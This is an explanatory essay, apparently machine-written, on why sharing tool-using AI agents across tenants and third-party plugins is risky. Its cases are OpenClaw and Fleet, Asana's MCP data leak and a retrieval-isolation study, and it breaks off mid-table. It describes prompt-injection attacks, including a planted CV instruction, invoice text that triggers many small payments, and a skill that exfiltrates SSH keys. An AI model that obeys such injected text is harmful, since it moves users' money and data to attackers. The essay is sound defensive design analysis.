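# Adding tenants and third-party plugins to AI agents that can spend money and send messages

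## Agents that can spend money and send messages, and what tenants and plugins add

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act, for instance by searching a mailbox, updating a record or paying a bill. An *agent framework* is the software that connects them. It lets the model call functions, known as *tools*, in a loop, and supplies the memory, credentials and settings the loop needs. Some agents have only tools for reading. Others can pay, buy, send email or post in public, and designers often put a *gate* in front of those tools. A gate is code outside the model that allows a tool call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. For example, a gate might allow a small payment but hold a large one for approval.

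The simplest agent of this kind has one owner, and its developer wrote all of its tools. Two additions change what the gate has to do. The agent may serve several *tenants*, which are people or organisations who share the system but whose data, money and accounts must stay separate. Or it may run *plugins*, which are third-party extensions. Designers often postpone both, and following a single payment from the model's output to the bank helps show why.

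### From model output to payment

A language model produces text, so other software has to carry out the actions it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema for its arguments. To request a tool, the model outputs a structured block with the tool's name and a set of named values. A request for a `pay` tool, for example, might name a payee, an amount and an account. The developer's application extracts those values, performs the operation and returns the result to the model as further input. This loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request. The model receives the tool's schema and the result, but not the code behind the tool.

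So ordinary program code holds the request before acting on it, and the gate goes at that point. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, a request passes through up to six steps: hooks (the developer's own functions, which run before the tool), deny rules, ask rules, a general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback that can ask a person. The order matters because a call that an allow rule approves never reaches the callback. If a developer writes "ask the owner above $100" into the callback and later puts the payment tool on the allow list to reduce other prompts, the limit stops working and no error appears. The same check in a hook would still run, because hooks come before allow rules.

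Anthropic says the callback receives the tool's name and input. GitHub's kit for its Copilot agents has a similar hook that can read the name and arguments and return a decision. A gate of this kind therefore evaluates a request using the tool name and input it receives.

An approved payment still needs a credential, because the bank has no record of the approval gate and checks the credential instead. This may be a password, a key, or an *OAuth token*, which is a revocable credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another. The credential's *entitlement*, the set of tenants or accounts it may act for, determines whose money can move. The credential may be stored in the agent's own environment, where other code running there may be able to read it, or inside the program that implements the tool. For deployments that need more protection, Anthropic recommends keeping it in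 a proxy outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds one and forwards the request only to permitted destinations.

The gate controls whether a call runs, and the credential determines on whose behalf it runs. Nothing in the loop ensures that the call is approved for the same party whose credential it uses. With one owner, they are the same by default, so the missing safeguard is easy to overlook.

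### Why payments and messages differ from reading

If an agent summarises a mailbox badly, the owner can ask again, but asking again doesn't undo an email or a transfer sent to a stranger by mistake. The stranger already has the email, and getting the money back depends on their goodwill or on a bank's dispute procedure.

The standard vocabulary for describing tools captures this only in part. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard from late 2024. According to AAIF (the Agentic AI Foundation), it replaces a separate integration for every tool with one shared contract. A program that offers tools to agents through this protocol is an *MCP server*. Its author can attach hints to each tool: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it deals with an open world of outside parties. In a post about these hints, the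 maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) contrast destructive changes with additive ones. By that definition, emails and payments both count as additive, because an email deletes nothing and a payment only adds a line to a ledger. The hint about repeated calls does cover one danger, since a payment tool that retries after a timeout may pay twice. The unofficial MCP Blog (2026) describes two proposed labels that address the problem more directly, one for tools that can send data out of the system and one for effects that someone can undo.

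Reading messages also exposes an agent to attack, which makes its tools for spending money and sending messages more dangerous. A model receives its owner's instructions and the mail it processes as a single stream of text, so an outsider can write an email that the model treats as an instruction. Text placed where a model will read it, and written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions, is called *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. He expects that developers may never fully remove the problem, because nothing inside a language model separates data from instructions.

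The developer Simon Willison calls a dangerous combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that handles invoices has all three because it opens and answers mail from strangers. It does damage through its outgoing tools, which is a reason to put the approval gate there. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification published in July, a human should always be able to deny a tool call. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of security work on the protocol, that this human approval is the primary defence and often the only one.

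### Hardy's compiler

Engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a program that has been induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988) told the original story, which he called "nearly true", in *The Confused Deputy*. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how customers used the language, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, where it updated a file called STAT. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed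 the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The obvious fixes fail. The compiler cannot reject names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to use them. It cannot reject everything in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Banning the name BILL would protect only one sensitive file. Hardy traced the fault to the licence, which gave the compiler a second source of authority. The code for debugging output had been correct until then, but now it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two and soon found programs that needed more than two.

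Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the file. A customer without access to BILL has no capability for it, so nobody needs to check file names.

An agent that pays bills is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It poses an added difficulty because a language model writes its requests, which is why David C calls these models "inherently confusable".

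### A bookkeeping assistant with one owner

Suppose a bakery owner uses an agent as a bookkeeping assistant. The agent can read the bakery's email, send email, and pay from the bakery's bank account. The gate requires the owner to approve every payment above $100 and every email to an address the agent has not written to before, and it lets everything else through.

Even here, the gate misses some attacks. Injected text in an invoice could set off twenty payments of $99, or $1,980 in all, without an approval prompt. A limit on the daily total would catch that. An attacker who has taken over a known supplier's mailbox could also ask for the bakery's figures, and the reply would need no approval. David C passes on a suggestion from Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model which processes text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this would stop the assistant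 from opening a supplier's invoice and paying it in the same run, so the owner would again have to do much of the work.

So the owner accepts some risk, and is entitled to, because the same person gives the approval, owns the account and the stored memory, and bears any loss. The assistant's *reach*, everything it could read or do if an attacker controlled it, is limited to the bakery's own mailbox and bank balance. The whole installation is inside one *trust boundary*, within which the designer assumes that no user or component attacks another.

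### Ten clients

The bakery's accountant offers the assistant to ten clients, all on one installation. Both of the gate's rules are now wrong, even though nobody has changed them.

The failure of the rule about new addresses is the hardest to notice. The list of known addresses now holds everyone's contacts, including the owner of a garage, who is also a client. An email containing the bakery's payroll can therefore go to the garage without a prompt, because the address is already known. As with Hardy's compiler, the code was correct until a second party's authority entered the system.

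The approval prompt also has to go to the right person. Suppose a $400 payment triggers one. If it goes to the accountant, she approves spending ten other people's money on invoices she may know little about. If it goes to whoever is using the assistant at that moment, the garage can approve a payment from the bakery's account. The client whose account will pay should approve the payment, and the gate can identify that client reliably only if the information comes from somewhere other than the arguments the model supplies.

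The credential determines which accounts the agent can pay from. The easiest arrangement is to use one credential that can pay from all ten accounts and pass the account number as an argument to the payment tool. If the model then supplies the wrong number, through its own error or an injected instruction, the payment comes from another client's account, and the bank receives a valid request. Using a separate credential for each account helps only if something other than the model chooses which one to attach.

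The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids a server to accept a token meant for another service. Under the same guidance, a server that hands out an identifier for unfinished work, such as a half-completed payment run, must not accept that identifier as proof of who is calling when it comes back with the next call. The server should store the work under a user ID from the verified token, so that another user who guesses the identifier cannot use it.

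One tenant's memory can reach another even when every payment and message goes to the right place. Anthropic warns that when several tenants share a container (a packaged environment for running software), settings and memory files can leak one tenant's context into another's session, because the SDK reads those files from disk by default. To prevent this, the developer has to turn off settings loading, turn off automatic memory separately (it loads even when settings loading is off), give each tenant its own configuration and working directories, and set outbound network rules for each tenant. Single-owner developers don't have to think about these steps, but with several tenants, each omitted step leaves a different opening.

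Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe how such a leak would look. A user's private budget, retrieved in one session, appears in a reply to a different user in another. They point out that every tool call involved can match what its user wanted. A gate that checks calls one at a time would then have no basis for blocking any of them.

### Twenty plugins

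Next the accountant installs twenty plugins, for receipts, exchange rates, tax forms and so on. Some are MCP servers, and others are *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The problems that follow would arise even if the agent had only one owner.

Even when the gate asks the right client about a $400 payment and the client approves it, the code that then runs was written by a third party. Qu and colleagues argue that most defences for agents constrain how the agent builds a call and assume that the tool works as described. Their example is an image-generation skill with hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a file that grants access to other machines, and sends it to a remote server. Of the eleven defences they compared, six did not address this problem and five, all for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw,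 addressed it only in part. Theirs is a position paper, and they based the ratings on analysis of the designs rather than on attacks, but no experiment is needed to show that an approval covers only the request and that the code carrying it out can do more than the request mentions.

Labels from the plugin's author offer little help. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files, so they require clients not to trust such labels from untrusted servers. They add that in practice most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no finer distinctions.

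According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a server that runs on the user's own machine has the same privileges as the application that started it. For example, Anthropic documents that a deny rule on a directory stops the agent's file tools and ordinary shell commands from writing there, but a script that the agent runs can still open the files and write to them. The gate controls only the requests that pass through it, and a plugin's code, once running, can act without making any. This is how an email plugin called postmark-mcp could copy every message it sent.

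Plugins can also affect one another. The exchange-rate plugin returns text, the model reads it, and the next request may go to the mail tool. The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server that did nothing improper, and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session, and inspecting plugins one at a time will not reveal it.

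### Ninety pairs, 190 pairs, and one rule

The number of pairs to keep apart grows roughly with the square of the number of tenants or plugins. Ten tenants make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and twenty make 380. The order counts because the bakery's data reaching the garage and the garage's data reaching the bakery are separate failures with separate victims. Twenty plugins make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, counting only whether two plugins can affect each other and ignoring the direction. An attack that draws each part of Willison's trifecta from a different plugin needs three plugins, and twenty plugins make 1,140 sets of three.

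A designer has to close all of these paths, but the count does not imply that the shared assistant is ninety times as dangerous as the bakery's. Most pairs will never include an attacker, and the paths do not fail independently, since one credential with an entitlement over all ten accounts opens all 90 at once. There are too many paths to close one by one. With separate checks for reading, sending and paying, the tenants alone would need 270 checks, and an eleventh client would add 60 more.

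A rule that the system enforces beneath the tools, at a layer every call must cross, can close many paths at once. Suppose payments can leave only through a proxy, which attaches the bank credential of the client who logged in to the session. The garage's session then carries only the garage's credential, so the bank rejects a request to pay from the bakery's account even if the model outputs that account number. This one rule closes all 90 payment paths without a list of pairs, and it needs no change when an eleventh client arrives. It resembles Hardy's capability in that the session holds the authority and no name in an argument can widen it.

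Memory needs the same kind of rule, with every file stored under the verified client's ID, and the list of known addresses needs one too. The drawback is that a bug in the shared rule reopens every path the rule closed.

Plugins are harder to cover this way. One sentence can describe what all ten clients need, which is access to their own accounts and nobody else's, but each of the twenty plugins needs something different. A designer could stop one plugin's code from touching another's by giving each plugin its own process and files and no network connection, but then the mail plugin couldn't send mail. Any route out that the plugin is allowed to use can also carry stolen data. Anthropic makes the same point about its proxy, through which an agent can send data to any domain on the allowed list. Even when plugins are isolated, text from one can influence the model's next call to another.

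Qu and colleagues doubt that hand-written policies for each tool can keep up with a large market of third-party skills. For twenty plugins, writing the policies in advance looks feasible. Someone would have to write one statement per plugin of what it may access, instead of judging 190 pairs of plugins, and the operating system or the network would enforce those statements. Someone would also have to check a plugin's statement again whenever its author ships an update.

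## OpenClaw: one trust boundary per installation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computer or server and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It runs continuously in the background, so it can act on a schedule as well as on request. A team at the United Nations University (UNU) runs a hosted version, and UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw had 363,000 stars on GitHub in April 2026. OpenClaw's maintainers avoided paths between tenants by designing each installation to serve only one party, so serving ten parties requires ten installations.

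The *gateway* is the central process of an installation. It holds the settings and credentials, receives messages, passes each one to an agent, and applies the rules about tools. Approval checks, or gates, are one small part of what it does. The owner can pair other devices, such as a Mac, with the gateway, and the agent can then run commands on those too.

### Who may share a gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows a gateway to serve a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. OpenClaw previously described its trust model as a single-user, personal-assistant model, but now lists group chats and use by several people as supported if everyone is inside the same trust boundary. The practical rule for companies barely changed, because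 OpenClaw already accepted a shared agent for one company team. It asked the company to use a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts, and never to sign the agent in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account.

This does not cover the accountant's ten clients, because clients such as the bakery and the garage have not agreed to trust each other with their bank accounts. The accountant's own office could share a gateway if she is content for any of her staff to use everything the agent can use.

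The maintainers also apply this boundary to bug reports. They close reports without action if the problem depends on hostile tenants sharing one gateway, or if the report shows only that injected text steered the model, without bypassing a login, policy or sandbox. So if the garage's owner found that she could read the bakery's conversations on a shared gateway, the maintainers would probably classify that as expected behaviour, and whoever set up the shared gateway couldn't count on a fix.

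### One set of tools for every sender

Everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools. An OpenClaw agent can run shell commands, read and write files, use network services and message anyone on its channels. If a shell command can read a bank credential, anyone who can get the agent to run commands can probably get it to pay, even without a payment tool.

OpenClaw gives the example of a Slack workspace where every member can message the agent. Any member can get the agent to run commands, browse and access files within its policy. Text that one member injects can lead the agent to change files or devices the others rely on. If the agent holds sensitive credentials, any member can try to extract them. An allowlist of senders keeps strangers out, but everyone on it can use the same agent permissions.

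This follows from the maintainers' priorities. They say that in most failures, someone simply messaged the bot and it did what they asked. They advise deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then considering the model, which they assume someone will manage to manipulate. That is sensible for one owner, but it means the system makes its main trust decision when it lets a person in and few distinctions between people after that.

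### What a session key does

OpenClaw keeps each conversation as a *session*, and the gateway uses a session key to decide which conversation a message belongs to. A message with the bakery's key goes to the bakery's history. According to OpenClaw's maintainers, the key only selects a route and doesn't authorise anyone. It can be mistaken for access control because each person normally ends up in their own conversation. Once the gateway has authenticated a caller, it trusts that caller across the whole gateway. The maintainers offer named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but describe them as guardrails for collaboration that don't isolate tenants. The Model Context Protocol's guidance for server authors also includes a warning against confusing sessions with access control.

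UNU reports that in a shared deployment, OpenClaw's default session mode puts everyone into a single context, which exposes one user's history, files and API keys to another. An owner can change a setting to give each sender a separate conversation, which OpenClaw recommends for shared inboxes. OpenClaw adds that this helps privacy but does not give each user separate authority on the machine.

Suppose the accountant goes further and gives each client a separate agent, but runs all ten on one gateway. By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every other agent's conversations, and can send messages into them. The garage's agent could find the bakery's payroll discussion if the garage's owner asked for it, or if an invoice contained an instruction to find it. Putting the garage's agent in a sandbox would stop it from searching other agents' conversations,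 but any agent still outside a sandbox could read the garage's. To prevent this, the accountant has to narrow the visibility setting or switch off messaging between agents.

In September 2026, OpenClaw widened agents' default access to transcripts. The release notes, *v2026.9.2* (2026), warned people with several agents on one gateway to review their settings before upgrading, because leaving the settings out would now let agents read and search other users' transcripts. The release also made sharing a gateway more convenient by letting people connect their own accounts with model providers and mention a teammate to draw attention to a message. These changes suit a team that trusts its members, but an operator who had put unrelated customers on one gateway could have exposed their conversations to each other by installing the update.

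### Approvals, and what happens without them

An OpenClaw operator can keep a list of allowed shell commands and have the gateway ask before running anything else. When the operator approves a command, the gateway ties the approval to that exact request and, where it can, to the file the command will run. The maintainers say this covers direct files on a best-effort basis and cannot follow every way a programming language loads code. For example, an operator might approve a script that prints a report. If the script loads a second file that someone else on the system has edited since the approval, it will run code the operator never saw.

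OpenClaw describes these approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent and says they do not isolate hostile tenants from each other. The approval prompt helps an owner catch an unwanted command. On a shared gateway, it does not settle whose approval should count, which was the question in the accountant's office, because the gateway trusts its authenticated operators and does not separate them into tenants.

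In the default configuration, which is meant for a single trusted operator, the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The maintainers say they intended this for ease of use and don't regard it as a vulnerability in itself. Owners can instead choose a stricter starting configuration published by OpenClaw, which refuses command execution, disables file and automation tools, and accepts connections only from the same machine.

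OpenClaw's maintainers refuse to support tenants or promise isolation they have not built, but they also ship defaults that give the agent a great deal of freedom, so the design is not cautious overall. Both choices rest on the assumption that the owner trusts everyone who reaches the agent. If that assumption fails, the permissive defaults make the damage worse.

### Fleet: a complete copy for each tenant

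In 2026 the maintainers added Fleet, an experimental tool for people who need to host tenants who don't trust each other. Fleet leaves the gateway's trust model unchanged and makes copies of the gateway. Each copy is a full gateway inside a container, which OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls a *cell*. Fleet creates, starts, stops, upgrades and removes the cells on one machine.

Each cell has its own stored conversations, credentials, workspace, messaging accounts and access token. Cells share no message router or data store. Each has its own internal network, so one cell cannot contact another directly by its container address. OpenClaw's *Fleet* gives the default limits per cell as 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes, which prevent one tenant from using up the whole machine. Fleet keeps the keys that encrypt a tenant's saved logins in a different directory from the tenant's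 other data, so a copy of that data does not include the keys. It also removes the system privileges that a process could use to break out of a container.

For the accountant, this closes most of the paths between clients. The bakery's cell holds only the bakery's bank credential, so a wrong account number from the model cannot move the garage's money. Each cell's memory files and list of known addresses also belong to one client. If each client also runs their own cell, the person who approves a payment is again the owner of the account that pays. Nobody has to write the 270 checks, because the components they would have covered are no longer shared.

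By default, a cell can connect to any outside address, so an attacker who takes over the bakery's agent through injected text can still send out the bakery's own data. OpenClaw supports two container programs for cells, Podman and Docker. With Podman, the operator can block all outgoing connections, though that would also cut the agent off from outside model providers and messaging services. With Docker, the operator has to write firewall rules on the host. Because a cell is an ordinary gateway, the operator should probably assume that commands run there without an approval prompt too, until someone changes the setting.

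OpenClaw describes three levels of separation for different kinds of tenant:

1. The default hardened container, for tenants who trust the operator and the machine.
2. A stronger barrier around each cell, for higher-risk work. Software such as gVisor or Kata Containers, or a small virtual machine, puts another layer between the cell and the host's operating system. Fleet does not set this up, so the operator has to.
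3. Separate virtual or physical machines under separate administration, for hostile tenants or for tenants who do not trust the same host operator.

A gateway still serves one trusted party at all three levels. At the default level, all tenants must also trust whoever runs the host. A host administrator can read the cells' data and tokens, swap the software a cell runs, or enter a container directly. OpenClaw states that it does not aim to resist a compromised host. Fleet stops clients from reaching each other's cells, but if the accountant runs the host, she can reach all ten clients' bank credentials, and so can anyone who steals her administrator login.

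### What Fleet leaves out

In the first release of Fleet, the maintainers deferred shared messaging accounts and a shared *ingress* (a common entry point that receives messages and passes them to the right tenant). They also deferred a lighter process for each tenant in place of a complete copy, control of cells on remote machines, and a self-service portal for tenants with billing and delegated administration.

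The maintainers' reason is that these features need explicit contracts for identity, routing, authorisation and failure domains, and they warn operators not to approximate them by sharing one gateway or its credentials. They don't elaborate, but the need for each contract is clear if the accountant wants all ten clients to text a single WhatsApp number. The system behind that number must establish who sent each message, which is hard when a bookkeeper uses her own phone to write on behalf of both the bakery and the garage. It must then route the message to the right cell and check whether the sender may order payments or only ask about balances. It also needs a defined behaviour for when it breaks, because a crash in one cell affects only one client, while a fault in the shared number could stop all ten or deliver the bakery's instructions to the garage's agent.

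So most items on the deferred list would bring tenants back together after Fleet has separated them. Adding any of these would again require deciding on whose behalf a request runs.

"Deferred" may also overstate how much is planned. In the first version, the maintainers already said that fleets across several machines belong in a different layer of software. A later version of OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* changes the heading "Deferred from the MVP" to "Current scope" and lists the items only as things that Fleet does not provide.

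### The case for deferring tenants

The best argument for OpenClaw's approach is that separate copies are easier to reason about than checks inside a shared program. Another team reached this conclusion independently of Fleet in *ADR-002*, a design record dated 13 March 2026. The team wanted to offer OpenClaw to business customers who needed strong isolation for compliance. It rejected a shared gateway with session-level separation because the isolation logic would be more complex, one tenant's heavy use could slow the others, and a failure could affect everyone. It chose instead to give each tenant a gateway with its own policy evaluation engine. *ADR-002* also lists the drawbacks of this design: it uses more resources when there are few tenants, there are many gateways to manage, and collecting figures across them takes extra work.

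The way agents run also favors a separate installation for each tenant. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* explains that each running agent is a long-lived process with a shell, a working directory and session files on disk. In a conventional web application, a developer can often keep customers apart by filtering database queries. But an agent that can run shell commands may bypass the database and open the files directly, so each tenant also needs a separate process and disk. Giving each tenant a complete copy of the installation is then a smaller change than it first appears.

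UNU's experience supports this too. UNU built a service that gives every user a separate OpenClaw workspace without changing OpenClaw's code. The service signs the user in, generates a configuration file, and starts a container that can reach only approved outside services. The team runs 93 automated tests of the isolation. UNU reports 300 to 400 registered users and an infrastructure cost below $450 a month, or roughly $1.10 to $1.50 per user. The cost is low mainly because workspaces shut down after 30 minutes without use. These are the team's own figures, and they may not include the cost of the models, which run on UNU's own hardware. Still, the project shows fairly directly that a team can add tenant isolation around an existing single-user agent.

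Another argument for this design is that most people start with one user. In Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup*, an OpenClaw user says a single gateway, with one configuration and one set of logs, is exactly what a beginner wants. Building tenant checks into every function would add complexity that these people don't need.

### The case against

One objection is that tenant identity is hard to add to software that began without it. Every stored conversation, memory file, scheduled job, cached result and credential needs an owner, and all code that reads one must check its owner. Old records may not show who owns them. A developer who leaves out an owner or a check gets no error, as with the accountant's list of known addresses.

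Fleet partly avoids this objection. The code inside a cell doesn't have to distinguish between tenants, because the cell identifies the tenant. The objection still applies to anything tenants must share, such as one phone number, one bill or one administration page. UNU had to build much of this shared infrastructure: sign-in, routing, a management console, and a way for outside events to reach a workspace that has shut down. The team says that features like webhooks and messaging over several channels can't be added later, since the platform has to handle routing and authentication for each user. Wrapping a single-user agent therefore leaves the agent's code unchanged, but someone still has to write the tenant code elsewhere.

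Another objection is cost. KinthAI's *OpenClaw Multi-Tenancy* estimates that a virtual machine per user costs $5 to $15 a month, whether or not the person uses it. KinthAI sells an alternative, so it benefits from making separate copies look expensive. At its prices, UNU's users would cost between $1,500 and $6,000 a month, several times what UNU reports paying. UNU seems to save mostly by sharing machines and shutting down idle workspaces. The cost objection is therefore weaker than KinthAI suggests for containers whose users are mostly away, and stronger for agents that must keep running to answer messages or for tenants who each need their own machine.

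The hardest objection to answer seems to be that people share single-user agents anyway. In an example that UNU doesn't present as a problem, a user checks on a data job from Telegram, and a colleague mentions the same agent in Slack to ask about yesterday's errors. Their conversation histories stay separate, but they use the same workspace and files. OpenClaw supports this if they trust each other. But a Slack channel's membership changes. When a contractor or a client joins, the agent may have a user outside its trust boundary even though nobody has changed its configuration.

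The same drift can happen with a single owner. The Trilogy AI writer describes a gateway run by one person, whose work and private life had become something like two tenants. All 15 agents could see the 14 secrets loaded into the gateway, so the work agents could read the token for a personal Telegram bot.

OpenClaw's decision to use separate copies seems sound on balance, but its defaults seem harder to defend. Careful operators can learn what to avoid from a published scope, but it doesn't protect those who never read it. A framework that supports only users who trust each other could still ask before running commands and keep conversations separate by default. A team whose members do trust each other would have to change a few settings, and a group that had wrongly assumed it was safe would lose less.

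### How other frameworks set their scope

Other projects have published similar limits, and at least one has made the opposite choice. These examples can't show how common deferral is, because they come only from projects that wrote down their scope. Nobody has drawn a representative sample or counted the frameworks that accept several tenants but have no published statement on isolation.

The documentation for OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, is the most explicit. It describes the software as intended for one user on a local workstation and inappropriate for several tenants on one instance, with no built-in authentication, isolation or scalability. The project invites people who need to support several tenants to ask about its enterprise version, so it has a commercial reason to leave that support out of the free version, in addition to any technical reason. OpenClaw's maintainers,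 by contrast, published Fleet alongside the rest of the project.

NVIDIA separates users more strictly. Its Secure Agent Workspace gives each user a virtual machine for running an agent, and NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* rules out using it as a shared workspace. NVIDIA argues that an agent's main ability is to run code it has just written, even when the task looks as harmless as summarising email. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, the *kernel*, so code that escapes from one container can reach the others. NVIDIA therefore asks for at least a virtual machine for this kind of agent. By that standard, the accountant would have to start her clients at Fleet's second level rather than the default. OpenClaw would presumably answer that the default is meant for tenants who already trust the operator and the host, but that trust doesn't make an agent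 that has read a malicious invoice any less likely to attack other tenants.

Unlike OpenClaw, GoClaw has built-in support for tenants. It is a rewrite of OpenClaw in Go, and it stores its data in a PostgreSQL database with separate workspaces, context files and sessions for each user. An administrator can give a single agent or user access to an MCP server, so two people on the same installation can have different tools. This is much closer to what the accountant first wanted, which was one installation that distinguishes between its clients. In GoClaw's own comparison, it uses about 35 MB of memory when idle, against more than 1 GB for OpenClaw. Ten OpenClaw cells would therefore use over 10 GB when idle, while one GoClaw process could serve all ten clients, though its database would need additional memory.

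GoClaw's developers wrote a new program, which is some evidence that tenants are hard to add to an existing one, though they also wanted a small program that starts quickly and runs on cheap servers. Tenants in a GoClaw installation share one database and a single encryption key for the API keys stored there, and the users listed as the installation's owners can manage every agent. A missing ownership check in GoClaw could therefore expose one client's data to another, which the same bug inside a Fleet cell could not do because each cell holds only one client's data. The project describes GoClaw's isolation as full, but a list of features doesn't show how well the checks work when one tenant attacks another.

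## Asana's tool server: one customer's data shown to another

Asana sells project-management software, and its customers share one online service instead of each running a copy. On 1 May 2025 the company released an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot to their Asana data. Asana's example requests are ordinary office work, such as finding the tasks due this week or adding a task to the marketing project. Customers had to opt in, and Asana warned on its developer page, *MCP Server*, that the server was an experimental beta and might have bugs.

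A bug in Asana's tool server could show one company's data to users at other companies. Asana found it on 4 June, nearly five weeks after the launch. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, thinks the bug had been there since the first release. Lyons reported in The Register that the server was offline from 5 to 17 June and that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the updates from Asana's public status page, which described the outage as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana also wrote to the customers concerned on 16 June.

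### What other customers could have seen

Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists the data at risk as task details, project metadata, team information, comments and discussions, and uploaded files. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana told another news site that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the 1,000 are probably the companies whose data might have leaked, rather than those whose data somebody saw.

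According to UpGuard, the bug exposed only what an MCP user had permission to see. "MCP user" here could mean the person whose data leaked or the person who received it. Asana's choice of whom to notify suggests the first reading, because if any MCP user could have read any customer's projects, Asana would have had to notify all 130,000 customers.

Asana told customers that the exposure did not come from a hack, and Lyons found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data. The lack of any indication is fairly weak evidence that nobody did, because someone who asks an assistant for a summary of open projects might not notice a line from another company. Asana also could not search the assistants, because other companies run them. It offered customers their logs and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs.

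### The unexplained cause

Asana's incident report did not describe the coding error. A spokesperson told Lyons that the company was preparing a full report, and UpGuard understood that customers would be able to request it. No public version seems to have followed, though some customers may know the cause.

Several security companies have published detailed guesses about the cause of the leak. Adversa AI attributes it to stored responses that the server reused without checking again which tenant was asking. This is plausible, and it would make the server a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but Adversa AI does not appear to have learned it from Asana. PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* blames a component for "multi-customer processing", which is a misreading of the initials MCP. It also dates the first reports to late May, before Asana had found the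 bug. Lee Neely, an editor of the SANS Institute's security newsletter, SANS NewsBites, comments more cautiously in its *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) that the server enforced access control incompletely. This is also conjecture, but it fits everything Asana has said.

Asana has since replaced the beta with a second version and scheduled the old server to shut down on 11 May 2026. Tokens for the new server work only there, which Asana says limits the damage if someone steals one. But the 2025 failure didn't involve a stolen token, so this change doesn't address that kind of failure.

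Whatever the cause, a gate on the customer's side would probably not have stopped the leak. The customer's assistant asked to read the customer's own projects, a harmless request that most gates would allow without a prompt. The fault was in the answer, which only Asana could check because only Asana knew who owned each record.

### Relevance and permission

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested where such a check has to be placed. They work at Red Hat and ran the experiment on OGX, the open-source framework in which they had implemented their own design. They studied *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages into the model's prompt. Many agents answer questions about company documents this way.

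Retrieval software usually ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who owns them. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example keeps all ten clients' documents in one searchable collection, and the garage's owner asks what she paid in wages in March. If the bakery's payroll summary matches her question more closely than any of her own documents, the software will rank it first.

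Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition as a formula. For a query *q* from a user *u*, the system should return a document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Ordinary search applies only the first half. Improving the search does not supply the second half, because a better ranking makes the bakery's payroll more likely to appear if it really is the closest match.

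OGX labels each document with its tenant when the document enters the collection. Before a search, the gate checks whether the user may use that collection at all, and after the search it removes any passage the user may not see. The gate denies access unless a rule grants it, and takes the user's identity from the login token.

Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may repeat anything it receives, so the permission check has to happen before a passage is added to the prompt. If only permitted passages reach the model, all tenants can share it. Ten tenants who each need the same two models can then use two deployments instead of twenty, which is the main saving over giving every tenant a complete copy of the system.

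### Four configurations

Arceo and Narsing created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal). Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the topics overlapped. They varied whether the loop of model requests and tool calls ran in the client's own program (*client-side orchestration*) or on the server (*server-side orchestration*), and whether the tenant gate was present.

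Each of the four configurations received 300 authorised queries, in which users asked for their own documents. It also received 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 prompt-injection probes. The injections were attempts to override the system's instructions, impersonate another role, exploit debugging features or manipulate the context. A cross-tenant probe counted as a leak if it returned even one passage the user had no right to see.

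| Who runs the loop | Tenant gate | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Absent | 100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
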